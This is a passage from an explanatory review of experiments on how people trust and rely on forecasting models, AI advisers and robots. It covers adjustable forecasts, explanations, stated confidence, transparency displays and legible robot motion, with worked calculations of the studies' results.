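Being able to adjust the forecasts mattered a great deal, but the size of the adjustment allowed made no measurable difference. People changed the forecasts by less than the limit.

A third experiment tested whether people would still accept the model after seeing their results. Participants made ten forecasts, learned their average error, and chose a method for ten more. More than 80 percent used the model in the second round, and most combined it with their own judgement. Of those who could adjust the model in the first round, 30 percent chose to use it unchanged in the second, compared with 12 percent of those who could not. However, the second group may have overestimated their own ability, because they had made no forecasts themselves and so had no errors of their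 own to learn from.

Adjustments of up to 10 percentiles did not increase the average error. In the second round, people who adjusted the model within this limit were off by 17.9 percentiles, about the same as the 18.2 for people who used the model alone. The error was 20.3 for those who could change the model freely and 24.5 for those who used only their own forecasts. People chose from the methods they were offered, so the groups may have differed in other ways, but the figures give an idea of what an organisation could gain from allowing small adjustments. If 47 percent of its forecasters used a fixed model and the rest worked alone, their average error would be about 21.5 percentiles. It would fall to about 19.8 if 71 percent used a model they could adjust by up to 10 percentiles and the rest worked alone.

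### Control or the feeling of it

An adjustment of 2 percentiles gives people little real control over a forecast that is typically off by 17.5. In the second experiment, that average error earned a bonus of 20 cents. Moving every forecast 2 percentiles in the right direction would have reduced the error only to about 15.5, which earned the same bonus. With adjustments of 10 percentiles, a perfect forecaster could have earned as much as 40 cents. If people had wanted control mainly to earn more, the larger adjustment should have attracted more of them.

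The result suggests that people wanted some part in the forecast, however small. They may have wanted to feel in control, or they may have felt the sense of fairness that Dzindolet's students described, since an adjusted forecast is partly one's own work. Either motive could also apply to help from a person. Dietvorst and colleagues tested this in a further experiment, in which some participants could use another person's forecasts instead of a model's. Letting participants adjust the forecasts by up to 5 percentiles raised the share who accepted the person's forecasts from 21 to 41 percent, and the share who accepted the model's from 46 to 69 percent. The increase was about the same for both, and more people accepted the model's forecasts than the person's, with or without the option to adjust them.

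If any feeling of involvement were enough, people should also accept a model more readily when they can influence how it works. Gubaydullina, Judek and colleagues tested this in *Creative Drive and Algorithm Aversion* (2021) with 157 students who predicted a share price of around €100. Of the students who had no influence over the forecasting program, 44 percent chose it, compared with 69 percent of those who could change each forecast by up to €5. A third group could decide, once, how much weight the program gave to market sentiment, one of its four factors, and 58 percent of them chose it.

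The increase from 44 to 58 percent was not statistically significant, and Gubaydullina and colleagues conclude that people want the final say over the result. But each group had only about 50 students, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. The gap between 58 and 69 percent could also be due to chance, so the experiment doesn't establish that changing the output works better than changing the input. The students also knew that sentiment had only a medium influence on the price, which may have made the offer less attractive.

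Cheng and Chouldechova (2023), in a paper also titled *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, found that people were less averse to an algorithm when they could choose which type to train, but not when they could change the factors it used. Combining control over the process with control over the outcome worked no better than either alone. When they repeated the earlier experiments, they only partly confirmed the benefit of adjustable forecasts. By contrast, Gubaydullina and colleagues and the bike-rental experiment in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* both found increases of more than 20 percentage points. The effect seems real, but its size may depend on the task and the participants.

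None of these experiments gave people a control that did nothing. Gubaydullina and colleagues suggest that future research might test the mere illusion of control, which could increase use of the program without making its forecasts worse. An organisation that gave its staff a fake control would be deceiving them. It might also make them more willing to accept a bad program, because the feeling of control doesn't depend on the program's accuracy.

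Real control can be useful when people know something that the model does not. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) reports that people who choose between forecasting models do not always find the best one but are often good at avoiding the worst. In the bike-rental experiment, 68 of the 280 participants made more accurate forecasts than the model, and 67 of those 68 had access to its predictions. Some were probably lucky, since a small change to an imperfect forecast will often improve it. Participants who could change the predictions freely made them less accurate overall, with an average error of 100 bikes compared with about 80 for the model.

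A tight limit on adjustments protects a good model from this kind of damage, but it also prevents people from correcting the model's worst mistakes. A shop manager who knows that the road outside will be closed next week may need to cut a sales forecast by half, which she couldn't do if changes were limited to 2 percent.

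## What explanations do to trust

A shop manager who can correct a sales forecast still has to work out which forecasts need correcting. An *explanation*, a stated reason for a machine's output or for why it may be wrong, is supposed to help her do so. Explanations often raise trust, but they bring it closer to the machine's actual reliability only if they help people tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Many do not, because checking them takes about as much effort as doing the task alone.

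The manager could learn three different things about her forecasting program, and each is useful only if she does something with it:

| Question | What the manager learns | What she must do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Why can the program go wrong? | It ignores roadworks. | Notice when there are roadworks, and doubt the forecast only then |
| Why did it make this forecast? | It expects high sales because Monday is a public holiday. | Check that the reason is true and would raise sales that much |
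| How sure is it? | It is 60 percent sure that sales will rise. | Compare 60 percent with her own chance of being right |

If she does none of these things, an explanation may still make her trust every forecast more, including the bad ones.

### Why a machine can go wrong

In the 2003 soldier-detection studies by Dzindolet and colleagues, telling students why the contrast detector might err kept them from distrusting a reliable detector after they had seen it make errors. But these students also trusted and relied on the detector more when that trust was unwarranted.

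One way to understand this is that the explanation changes what an error tells people. Take again the all-or-none thinker who was 95 percent sure that a machine worked, and whose estimate of its accuracy fell from 97 to 52 percent after one error. Suppose she had known why even a working machine is wrong 15 percent of the time, while a broken one is wrong half the time. After one error, the probability that it works is

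(0.95 × 0.15) / (0.95 × 0.15 + 0.05 × 0.5) = 0.85

Her estimate of its accuracy falls only from 83 to 80 percent. If the machine is right 85 percent of the time, the explanation has kept her from distrusting it unfairly. But if it is right only 60 percent of the time, a reassuring explanation of its errors will make her slower to notice.

To match their trust more closely to a machine's reliability, people have to recognise the cases in which it is likely to err. Someone who knows that a detector mistakes shadows for soldiers can doubt it on shady slides and trust it on the others. Students who saw each slide for less than a second had little chance to do this. A warning can help when people are able to act on it. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2025 experiment in which explaining an AI's weaknesses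 improved people's performance with it in a dynamic control task.

### A robot that reports its readings

Wang, Pynadath and Hill (2016), in *Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team*, describe the 2003 explanation as more or less an "excuse", because students received it before they started and could not use it to judge a particular verdict. They instead tested explanations that came with each recommendation. Their 140 participants searched eight buildings in a simulated town on each of three missions. A simulated robot scanned each building first and declared it safe or dangerous, and participants then chose whether to put on protective gear, which took time. Anyone who entered a dangerous building without the gear died in the simulation and had to restart the mission.

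One version of the robot was always right, while the other had a faulty camera that missed gunmen, so it sometimes declared a dangerous building safe. Some participants received only the robot's verdict, while others also received readings from its chemical sensor, camera and microphone, or a statement such as "I am 78% confident about this assessment." The microphone could pick up an unfriendly conversation where the camera had detected nobody, and the robot's confidence fell when its sensors disagreed.

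A companion paper, Wang, Pynadath and Hill (2016), *The Impact of POMDP-Generated Explanations on Trust and Performance in Human-Robot Teams*, adds a version that reported only the chemical sensor and the camera. (A POMDP is a mathematical model for making decisions under uncertainty, which the robot used.) The results for the robot with the faulty camera were:

| What came with the verdict | Trust in the robot's ability (1 to 7) | Recommendations followed | Correct decisions | Missions completed |
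|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.3 | 74% | 72% | 52% |
| Two sensor readings | 4.3 | 77% | 74% | 43% |
| Three sensor readings | 6.1 | 82% | 87% | 94% |
| Stated confidence | 6.2 | 85% | 92% | 97% |

The two-sensor report raised neither trust nor performance. A participant who doubted the camera still could not tell whether a particular building was safe. The microphone reading or the confidence figure gave her a reason to put on the gear in some buildings and not in others. When the robot was always right, explanations did not significantly affect anything the researchers measured.

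The table also allows an estimate of how well people separated good advice from bad. About one in six of the faulty robot's recommendations was wrong. Following a right recommendation counts both as following and as a correct decision, so only the wrong recommendations make the two columns differ. If people follow a share *w* of the wrong ones, then

correct decisions − recommendations followed = (1 − *w*)/6 − *w*/6 = (1 − 2*w*)/6

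By the unrounded figures, people who got no explanation followed about 57 percent of the wrong recommendations and 78 percent of the right ones. People who were told the machine's confidence followed about 28 percent of the wrong ones and 96 percent of the right ones. These estimates are rough because people who died searched some buildings again, but they suggest that stating confidence helped people tell right recommendations from wrong ones, though the total share they followed did not change significantly.

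Participants who saw the faulty robot's confidence often rejected its bad advice, yet they rated its ability at 6.2, as highly as participants with the same explanation rated the perfect robot. The trust ratings alone would have misleadingly suggested overtrust. Wang and colleagues suggest that people trusted the robot more because the explanation made it more useful to them. People who saw only a confidence figure also felt they understood how the robot made decisions, although the figure gave no information about how it worked and they could not have known that the camera was broken.

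Some of the difference may have other causes. Wang and colleagues ran the study in two rounds and added the two helpful explanations in the second, so differences between the rounds could account for part of the gap between those explanations and no explanation. They also excluded 18 people with incomplete data, all of whom had received explanations. If the least patient participants dropped out, the groups that received explanations would look better than they should.

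### Seeing how a model works

Another way to explain a model's output is to show people the whole model. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. The model multiplied each feature of an apartment, such as its floor area, by a fixed weight and added up the results. Some participants saw these weights, while others saw only the features and the predicted price. The model used either two features or eight, but its predictions were the same for nearly all the apartments, so differences in behaviour came from the presentation.

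In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who could see the workings of the two-feature model were best at guessing what it would predict, but they did not follow it more closely than people who saw the eight-feature model without its workings. On ordinary apartments, both groups would have been more accurate if they had copied the model.

The researchers also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it valued this apartment $700,000 above an otherwise identical one with a single bathroom. Participants who could see the model's workings had the information needed to spot the mistake, but they stayed closer to the inflated prediction than participants who could not. The result was the same in a second experiment with 750 people and prices scaled down to typical American levels.

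Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the extra numbers distracted people from the odd apartment. In the third experiment, people estimated all the prices before they saw the model, and those who then saw its workings corrected its mistakes better than in the first two experiments. In the fourth, some participants saw a note saying the apartment was unusual. The note was a much simpler explanation than the full model, but it alerted people when to be careful and almost eliminated the harm from showing the workings.

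### Reasons that persuade people of wrong answers

Before 2020, several studies found that people made more accurate decisions when an AI explained its recommendations. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that in these studies the AI was usually much more accurate than the people. In one study, people trying to detect fake hotel reviews were right 51 percent of the time on their own and 75 percent with the AI, but the AI alone was right 87 percent.

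When an AI is much better than people at a task, an explanation that makes them follow it more often will improve their results, even if it doesn't help them recognise wrong answers. Suppose an explanation makes people accept 10 more of every hundred recommendations, right and wrong alike, on questions with two possible answers. If the AI is right 87 percent of the time, they gain 8.7 correct answers per hundred and lose 1.3, a net gain of 7.4. If it is right half the time, the gains and losses cancel out.

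Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks in which the AI was about as accurate as people. Participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from the US law school admission test. Everyone who received the AI's recommendation also saw its confidence. Some were also shown an explanation, either highlights on the influential words in a review or a short argument for an answer to a logic question.

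People working alone were right about beer reviews 82 percent of the time, and the AI was right 84 percent of the time. People who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence were right 89 percent of the time. Adding highlighted words as an explanation gave 88 percent, which was not significantly different. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on the other two tasks either. For beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's chosen answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

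The explanations did better on book reviews the AI got wrong, where people were about 5 percent more accurate with highlighted words than with the AI's confidence alone. Most of these were reviews that people found easy, and someone who can already see that an answer is wrong is less likely to be persuaded by an argument for it.

Bansal and colleagues also tried giving people a reason for the second most likely answer whenever the AI was unsure. As intended, people agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but their accuracy did not improve significantly, perhaps because a person who rejects the AI's answer still has to find the right one.

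Of these tasks, the logic questions most resemble advice from a language model. The AI could not produce good arguments for its answers, so the researchers adapted explanations of the correct answers from a test-preparation book and wrote arguments for the wrong answers in the same concise style. People could not judge whether an answer was right by how well its argument read. A language model can now write a fluent argument for almost any answer, so the same problem should arise wherever the reader cannot check the argument. Bansal and colleagues did not test a model that wrote its own reasons or answered follow-up questions. A reader who can ask for a source or a calculation may be better able to catch a mistake if she checks the response.

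### The effort of checking

People benefit from an explanation only if they examine it. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tried to make people examine the explanations an AI gave them. Their 199 participants looked at photographs of meals and had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, then choose a replacement with less carbohydrate and a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75 percent of the time. It explained each suggested replacement by listing how much carbohydrate it would save and how similar it would taste.

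Some participants saw the suggestion and explanation immediately, in some cases with a statement of the AI's confidence when it was unsure. Others used designs that the researchers call *cognitive forcing functions*, which interrupt people's habit of accepting an answer without thinking. These participants had to answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see the suggestion. The shares who picked the right ingredient were:

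| Help from the AI | All meals | Meals the AI got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 49% |
| Immediate suggestion and explanation | 56% | 8% |
| Forced reflection | 57% | 27% |

The AI helped people overall but badly misled them when it was wrong. Forcing people to reflect reduced the share of its wrong ingredient suggestions that they accepted from 64 to 48 percent.

Forced reflection hardly changed total accuracy because people also seem to have made less use of good suggestions. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals, and we calculate that people's accuracy on the rest fell from about 72 to 67 percent. Forced reflection is therefore most useful where accepting a wrong suggestion does much more harm than rejecting a right one.

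Participants found the forced designs more complex, and those who trusted the AI more tended to do worse on the meals it got wrong. The benefit depended on how much people enjoyed thinking hard. When the AI was wrong, forced reflection raised the share who chose both the right ingredient and the best replacement from 2 to 11 percent among those who enjoyed it more. Among the rest, the share rose from 3 to 6 percent, an increase that was not statistically significant.

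Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people who accept an AI's answer without checking have often decided that checking isn't worth the effort. Suppose the AI is wrong 20 percent of the time, and a right answer earns 50 cents more than a wrong one. If checking always reveals an error and leads to the right answer, it is worth 0.2 × 50, or 10 cents on average. Someone who values the effort of checking at 15 cents will accept the AI's answer. An explanation makes checking worthwhile for that person only if it reduces the effort to less than 10 cents' worth.

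In many earlier experiments, reading and judging an explanation took about as much effort as answering the question. Vasconcelos and colleagues chose mazes, where checking a path is much easier than finding one. Participants had to pick the real exit out of four, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80 percent of the time. Some saw only its answer, while others also saw its path highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall.

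In the first study, with 340 people, the highlighted path reduced how often people accepted wrong answers in mazes of 50 by 50 squares but made no difference in mazes of 10 by 10 or 25 by 25. The researchers had expected a reduction in the 25 by 25 mazes too, so their theory correctly predicted the direction of the effect but not the maze size at which it would start.

Later studies tested other parts of the theory. People accepted fewer wrong answers when the explanation was easier to follow, such as a highlighted path instead of a list of directions, and when a correct answer paid more. They also valued explanations more when the mazes were harder or the explanations were clearer.

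The mazes show that people can use an explanation without being forced to reflect, but they are an unusually favourable case because the explanation for every wrong answer contained a visible mistake. The explanation of an apartment's price lacks this feature, because the sum can be correct even when the model gives bathrooms too much weight. A program that misreads an X-ray may also highlight an area that looks suspicious to the doctor. An explanation as easy to check as the maze path would point to something she can verify quickly, such as an earlier scan that already showed the same mark.

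### When stated confidence is useful

A machine's stated confidence is *calibrated* if it matches how often the machine is right. About 70 percent of the answers it gives with 70 percent confidence should be correct. Whether a person's trust is calibrated also depends on the person, who can ignore perfectly calibrated confidence or believe a figure that is far too high.

Many models are overconfident until somebody corrects their scores. For the review tasks, Bansal and colleagues adjusted the AI's scores to fit its results on a separate set of reviews. If answers with a score of 95 percent are right only 80 percent of the time, for example, the adjusted score is 80 percent. For the logic questions, however, their display rescaled the confidence in the two most likely answers so that they added up to 100 percent. If a model gave four answers probabilities of 40, 20, 20 and 20 percent, the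 top answer would appear with a confidence of 67 percent, much higher than its real chance of being right.

An AI's stated confidence is useful only if it is higher for right answers than for wrong ones, and calibration doesn't guarantee this. An AI that is right on 84 percent of beer reviews would be calibrated if it stated 84 percent confidence every time, but nobody could use that figure to tell which reviews it had got wrong.

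Bansal and colleagues' AI met this condition. It was right on 24 of the 25 beer reviews where its confidence was highest, but on only 18 of the other 25. Suppose a person follows it on the first group and judges the second group alone, with her usual accuracy of 82 percent. She will be right on

24 + 25 × 0.82 = 44.5 reviews out of 50, or 89 percent

This equals the average accuracy of the people who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence, but the match does not prove that they used this strategy. In a sample of participants' comments across all three tasks, only 22 percent mentioned using the confidence figure, and 6 percent described a threshold above which they accepted the AI's answer. People may also find the reviews that confuse the AI harder than the rest. Everyone who received a recommendation also saw its confidence, so the experiment cannot show how much of the gain came from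 the confidence figure.

The calculation shows when an AI's confidence should change a decision. A person who expects to be right 82 percent of the time should follow the AI when its confidence is 95 or 85 percent, but trust herself when it is 75 percent. The AI's confidence therefore helps only people who have a fair idea of their own accuracy, unlike the overconfident doctor who overrules a better program. It also cannot help people spot errors that the model makes with high confidence, such as the one among the 25 high-confidence beer reviews.

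Such errors are common when a model is given something it was not trained on. A conventional program trained only on cats and dogs may label a squirrel a cat with high confidence, because those are its only two categories. *Investigating the Effects of Classification Model Error Type on Trust-relevant Criteria* (Harris, Capiola and colleagues, 2025) describes models that instead give low confidence to unfamiliar images, so that a person can take over. In earlier experiments cited in the paper, people performed better and decided faster with these models than with conventional ones. People rated models that were often wrong but stated high confidence as the least trustworthy.

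Harris and colleagues then asked whether the reason for low confidence matters. In each of five rounds, 130 participants had 18 seconds to correct a model's labels on 15 pictures. Five labels were wrong, and a yellow border marked each as low-confidence. For half the participants, the model had confused cats and dogs, while for the others it had mislabelled animals it could not have recognised, such as squirrels.

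Participants who saw the unfamiliar animals thought it was clearer how the model worked, and they decided faster. But they corrected fewer errors and were no more willing to rely on the model. Their sense of understanding was not evidence that they could make better decisions, and the same was true of the people who felt they understood Wang's robot from a confidence figure.

Showing people an AI's confidence can also improve their trust without making the person and machine together better than the machine alone. Knowing when an AI is unsure does little for people who have no better answer of their own. Harris and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment by Zhang and others in which participants predicted people's income category, and confidence figures for each case brought their trust closer to what the AI deserved. According to Bansal and colleagues, participants with the AI's help were right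 73 percent of the time, compared with 75 percent for the AI alone.

People may pay less attention to a system's confidence figure when the system also gives reasons. Wang and colleagues cite research on risk in which people gave less weight to numbers when they also received anecdotal evidence. A persuasive argument might therefore reduce the effect of a stated confidence of 60 percent. When a language model writes "I am 90 percent sure", that statement is also just generated text, and it deserves no weight until someone has checked, over many such statements, how often the answers were right.

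### Learning which explanations to believe

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, and found that, on average, whether the AI explained its answer or stated its confidence had no significant effect on performance. People working with AI did better on average than people alone, but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better.

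Whether the person or the AI was better at the task mattered much more. In three experiments with the same design, the AI was right 73 percent of the time. People identifying birds were right 81 percent of the time on their own and 90 percent with the AI's help. People detecting fake hotel reviews were right only 55 percent of the time on their own and 69 percent with help, which was still less than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

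An average close to zero can also hide explanations that help in some settings and do harm in others. Berger and colleagues reanalysed the same studies and separated those in which people learned the correct answer after each case. They measured the difference between people with AI and the better of the two alone, in standard deviations:

| Explanations given | Results | Average difference (95% interval) |
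|---|---|---|
| With feedback | 24 | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) |
| Without feedback | 148 | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) |

Feedback could teach people which kinds of explanation tend to come with wrong answers. A doctor might learn that a program is usually wrong when it highlights the edge of a scan. Without feedback, she can judge an explanation only by whether it seems right.

The evidence for this is still weak. Only 10 of the 74 papers included feedback, and none compared the same task with and without it, so the studies with feedback may differ from the rest in other ways. Bansal and colleagues gave participants feedback after every case, but explanations did not improve their results over showing the AI's confidence alone. Participants judged at most 50 reviews or 20 logic questions, which may have been too few to learn which explanations to believe.

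## What people can see of a machine

*Visibility* is what a person can observe of a machine's state, planned actions, errors and past record, apart from any explanations it gives. A doctor, for example, can learn which of a program's explanations to believe only if she sees how its answers turn out. People usually trust a machine more when they can see more of it, but they do not always make better decisions. Some of what they see, such as a friendly face or a screen full of data, does little to help them predict when the machine will be wrong.

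### What the machine is doing and what it expects

Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, set out what the supervisor of a robot or a planning program might need to see. They started from Mica Endsley's theory of situation awareness, in which people perceive what is around them, understand what it means, and predict what will happen next. Their model has a level for each of these steps:

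| Level | What the supervisor sees | Example: a drone looking for a missing boat |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The machine's state, goal and next action | It is flying to the northern sector. |
| 2 | Its reasoning and constraints | The current runs north, and it has fuel for only one sector. |
| 3 | What it expects to happen, and how uncertain that is | It should finish in 40 minutes, but fog may slow it down. |

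Researchers call this *transparency*. The term is broader than visibility because it also covers stated reasons, which make up level 2. A display need not include all three levels, since a supervisor in a hurry may need only the proposed action and its likely result.

Chen and colleagues do not expect trust to rise with transparency, since a supervisor who can see that a machine is unreliable should trust it less. They also warn that each addition to a display gives the supervisor more to read.

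*Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016) tested the model with participants who supervised several unmanned vehicles. For each mission, a program recommended one plan and offered an alternative. Participants completed eight missions at each of three levels of detail. In three of every eight missions, outside information, such as the commander's intentions, made the recommended plan wrong, so anyone who always accepted it would have been right 62.5 percent of the time.

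*The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017) reports that participants accepted about 76 percent of the correct recommendations when they saw only the basic plan, 87 percent when they also saw the program's reasoning, and 89 percent when they saw its uncertainty too. The last two figures did not differ significantly, so the reasoning accounts for most of the gain. More detail did not increase participants' workload or the time they took to decide.

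According to Bhaskara, trust rose only when the display included the program's uncertainty. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018), a review of three research programmes, suggests that when a machine shows what it does not know, people come to trust it to recognise its own limits. This would also explain why participants in Wang and colleagues' experiment rated the faulty robot so highly when they could see its confidence.

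The extra detail sometimes has drawbacks. In a replication that the review describes, participants again did best with the most information, but they took longer to decide. *Intelligent Agent Transparency* (2016), an evaluation of a similar interface, reports that people performed better when the interface showed uncertainty but seemed to find it less usable.

### When more information stops helping

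In another experiment in the 2018 review, participants watched for threats in a simulated environment while keeping track of a robot that carried a squad's supplies. They understood the robot better and trusted it more when they could see its predictions as well as its actions and reasons. Also showing them its uncertainty brought no further benefit.

Adding a small detail to a machine's explanation can lead people to make worse decisions. In an experiment with a simulated convoy, a program called RoboLeader recommended route changes to participants who were busy with several other tasks. Some participants saw only the recommendation, others also saw a reason, such as dense fog ahead, and a third group saw the reason and the age of the report, such as one hour. When participants had limited information about the routes, those who saw the reason alone chose better routes and were less likely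 to accept bad recommendations without thinking. Those who also saw the age of the report did about as badly as those who saw no reason, yet both groups reported more trust in the program than the group that did best.

The age of a report is hard to interpret because fog may clear within an hour or last all day. A participant who reads "1 hour" cannot easily tell whether to believe the recommendation more or less. In a second experiment, participants also had information about the alternative route. The reasons then helped little, and people who described themselves as prone to complacency seemed to do worse with them.

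Bhaskara reviewed five early experiments, including several of these, and concluded that some transparency improved performance but that too much could reduce it. A larger meta-analysis by Sargent and others in 2023 found substantial average benefits. Short (2026), in *Weather Forecasting Automation Error Type, Reliability, and Transparency Affect Use*, gives its effect sizes:

| Effect of transparency on | All tasks | Routine operation | When the automation failed |
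|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 0.81 | 0.72 | 1.12 |
| Reliance | 0.45 | 0.22 | 0.92 |
| Errors | −0.99 | −1.02 | −0.44 |

The last column is the most worrying because transparency increased people's reliance most, and reduced their errors least, when the automation failed. Since errors still fell, people may have been relying on the parts of the system that still worked, but the averages don't show whether they were. The averages also combine very different displays, such as a confidence figure, a description of the system and a map of raw data.

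### Errors on easy tasks

People can also see a machine's mistakes, and some mistakes look worse than others. Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson (2006), in *Automation Failures on Tasks Easily Performed by Operators Undermine Trust in Automated Aids*, had participants search for targets with an automated aid. In their first study, the aid missed targets on either easy or difficult trials. In the second, its errors were either misses or false alarms, and it made them either on difficult trials only or on both easy and difficult ones. Errors on tasks that participants found easy undermined their trust in the aid.

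The memory experiment by Yang and colleagues is weak evidence for the same idea. When people ended up with a wrong answer after bad advice, they lost slightly more trust if their first answer had been correct.

Someone who sees a machine miss an obvious target may well suspect that it misses harder ones too. This inference is sound for a human helper because people tend to find the same things difficult. A colleague who overlooks a soldier standing in the open will probably also overlook one behind a bush. The inference is also sound for a machine if it finds the same things difficult as people do, or if the miss suggests a general fault such as a dirty lens.

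Machines and people often fail in different cases. A detector that looks for contrast may miss a soldier whose uniform matches the sand behind him, although a person would recognise the human shape at once. The same detector may find a soldier in deep shadow whom a person would miss. Its failure to find the soldier on sand is a reason to doubt it on other sandy images, but not on shady ones.

A machine that makes easy errors can even be the better partner. Suppose two detectors each judge 100 slides, half of them easy for people and half hard, and each gets 85 right. A person working alone gets 49 of the easy slides right and 30 of the hard ones. She decides to judge the easy slides herself and to follow the detector on the hard ones:

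| | Detector's errors on easy slides | Detector's errors on hard slides | Slides they get right together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 10 | 5 | 49 + 45 = 94 |
| Detector B | 0 | 15 | 49 + 35 = 84 |

Detector A is much more useful to her because it does well on the slides she judges poorly, but she will probably trust it less. Unless somebody gives her the correct answers, she will notice nearly all of its ten errors on easy slides but few of either detector's errors on hard ones, so Detector B will look almost perfect. To correct this impression, she needs to know how each detector does on the slides she cannot judge herself.

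### The data behind a forecast

Showing people the data a machine used might help them catch its mistakes without relying on its reasons. Short tested this in two experiments, analysing 202 of 208 students in the first and 161 of 163 in the second. Participants advised a school whether to close because of snow, and were told to recommend closing if six inches or more would fall. For each decision, they read a fictitious forecaster's prediction, rated their trust in it from 1 to 6, gave their advice, and then learned how much snow had fallen.

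Following the forecasts would have led to the right decision 70 percent of the time for some participants and 90 percent of the time for others. Everyone made ten decisions with the forecast alone and ten with the weather data as well. The data consisted of symbols for temperature, humidity and air pressure, and a map of the storm and the wind.

In the first experiment, the data always agreed with the forecast, even when the forecast was wrong. This represents a forecaster who draws the right conclusion from the evidence but is surprised by the weather. In the second, the data agreed with the snow that actually fell, so a wrong forecast could conflict with its own data, as it might if the program had miscalculated. Seeing the data had these effects:

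| | Data agreed with the forecast | Data agreed with the actual snowfall |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in each forecast | Higher | Higher |
| Trust in the forecaster at the end | No clear change | Higher, mainly for the less reliable forecaster |
| How often people followed the forecast | No clear change | Less often |
| Accuracy of decisions | Lower | No clear change |

Neither kind of data made people more accurate, and in the first experiment their accuracy fell. Short's statistical model of that experiment implies that someone who was right 70 percent of the time without the data would be right about 62 percent of the time with it.

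Some of this fall may come from the choice of forecasts, because Short used different lists for the decisions with and without data. The closer a forecast was to six inches, the less likely participants were to follow it. In the lists without data, two of the three forecasts of exactly six inches were wrong, compared with one of the four in the lists with data. Overruling these forecasts was therefore right more often when people had no data.

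In the second experiment, people could in principle have used the data to spot wrong forecasts, and they overruled the forecaster more often. But their accuracy did not clearly change, so the extra forecasts they overruled must have been right about as often as wrong. Several participants found the symbols confusing, and nobody had told them how to convert the symbols into inches. Two signs of heavy snow could mean anything from four to six inches, so they did not settle the decision.

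The data also made people less sensitive to the difference between a good forecaster and a mediocre one. At the end of the second experiment, participants trusted the 90 percent forecaster more than the 70 percent forecaster by 0.84 points without the data, but by only 0.42 points with it. In Lee and See's terms, the data lowered the resolution of participants' trust. More than half the participants in each experiment thought that the forecaster who showed data was more accurate, although both were equally reliable.

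A smaller gap in trust between more and less reliable machines can be justified if people make better use of the less reliable ones. In a 2024 experiment by Gegoff and others, which Short summarises, participants directed unmanned vehicles with advice that was right 65 or 90 percent of the time. More transparency narrowed the gap, but also made people more accurate and less likely to reject good advice from the less reliable system. Short's participants gained trust without these improvements.

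### The machine's record

Chen and colleagues cite a proposal by John Lee that operators should be able to see a machine's past performance as well as its present state. In the snowfall experiments, a running score could have corrected some participants' overestimates of the forecaster's error rate. Participants learned after every decision whether the forecast had been right, but they had to keep count themselves. Those with a forecaster that was right 70 percent of the time remembered an error rate of about 32 percent, close to the true 30. Those with one that was right 90 percent of the time remembered 16 percent in one experiment and 18 in the other, when the true rate was 10.

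A score on the screen would correct this memory, though perhaps not the decisions that follow from it, since most students in the soldier-detection studies chose their own answers even after learning that the detector had done better. People can also draw the wrong conclusion from an accurate score. Short considers that participants relied too much on the 70 percent forecaster, because they followed it 82 to 85 percent of the time instead of 70. But someone who cannot tell which forecasts are wrong does best by following all of them. If she picks the forecasts to follow at random, her accuracy will be:

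| Share of forecasts followed | Calculation | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.70 × 0.70 + 0.30 × 0.30 | 58% |
| 85% | 0.85 × 0.70 + 0.15 × 0.30 | 64% |
| 100% | 1.00 × 0.70 | 70% |

The same reasoning helps explain why participants with the 90 percent forecaster were less accurate than its forecasts. They followed it about 90 percent of the time. If they had chosen which forecasts to reject at random, they would have been right on only 82 percent of decisions. To do better than the forecaster, they needed to know which forecasts to doubt, and an overall score does not show that. A separate score for forecasts close to six inches would have been more useful, because all the forecaster's serious errors fell within two inches of that threshold.

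### How a robot moves

A person working next to a robot has little time to read a screen and can learn more by watching the robot. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two qualities of motion. Motion is *predictable* if it matches what an observer who knows the robot's goal would expect, and *legible* if an observer who does not know the goal can quickly work it out.

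Making a robot's movement predictable can conflict with making its goal clear early. Suppose a robot reaches for the left of two cups that are close together. The most predictable movement is a straight line, but for most of the way it could lead to either cup. If the robot swings its arm out to the left, an observer can guess the goal sooner, although the movement looks less natural.

Pagliarani and colleagues measure legibility by the probability an observer gives to the robot's true goal, averaged over the movement, with more weight on the early moments:

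legibility = sum of (weight × probability) / sum of weights

If we check at four moments, weighted 4, 3, 2 and 1, the observer might give the left cup probabilities of 0.5, 0.5, 0.7 and 1.0 during the straight reach. The legibility is then (2.0 + 1.5 + 1.4 + 1.0) / 10 = 0.59. For the wide reach, the probabilities might be 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, which gives a legibility of 0.85.

Legible motion helps people coordinate with a robot, for example by moving a hand out of the way in time. It does not show whether the robot is good at the task, since a robot can make clear which cup it is reaching for and still drop it. Designers can also use motion to show a robot's limits. A robot that strains to lift a heavy box and fails shows people fairly clearly what it cannot do.

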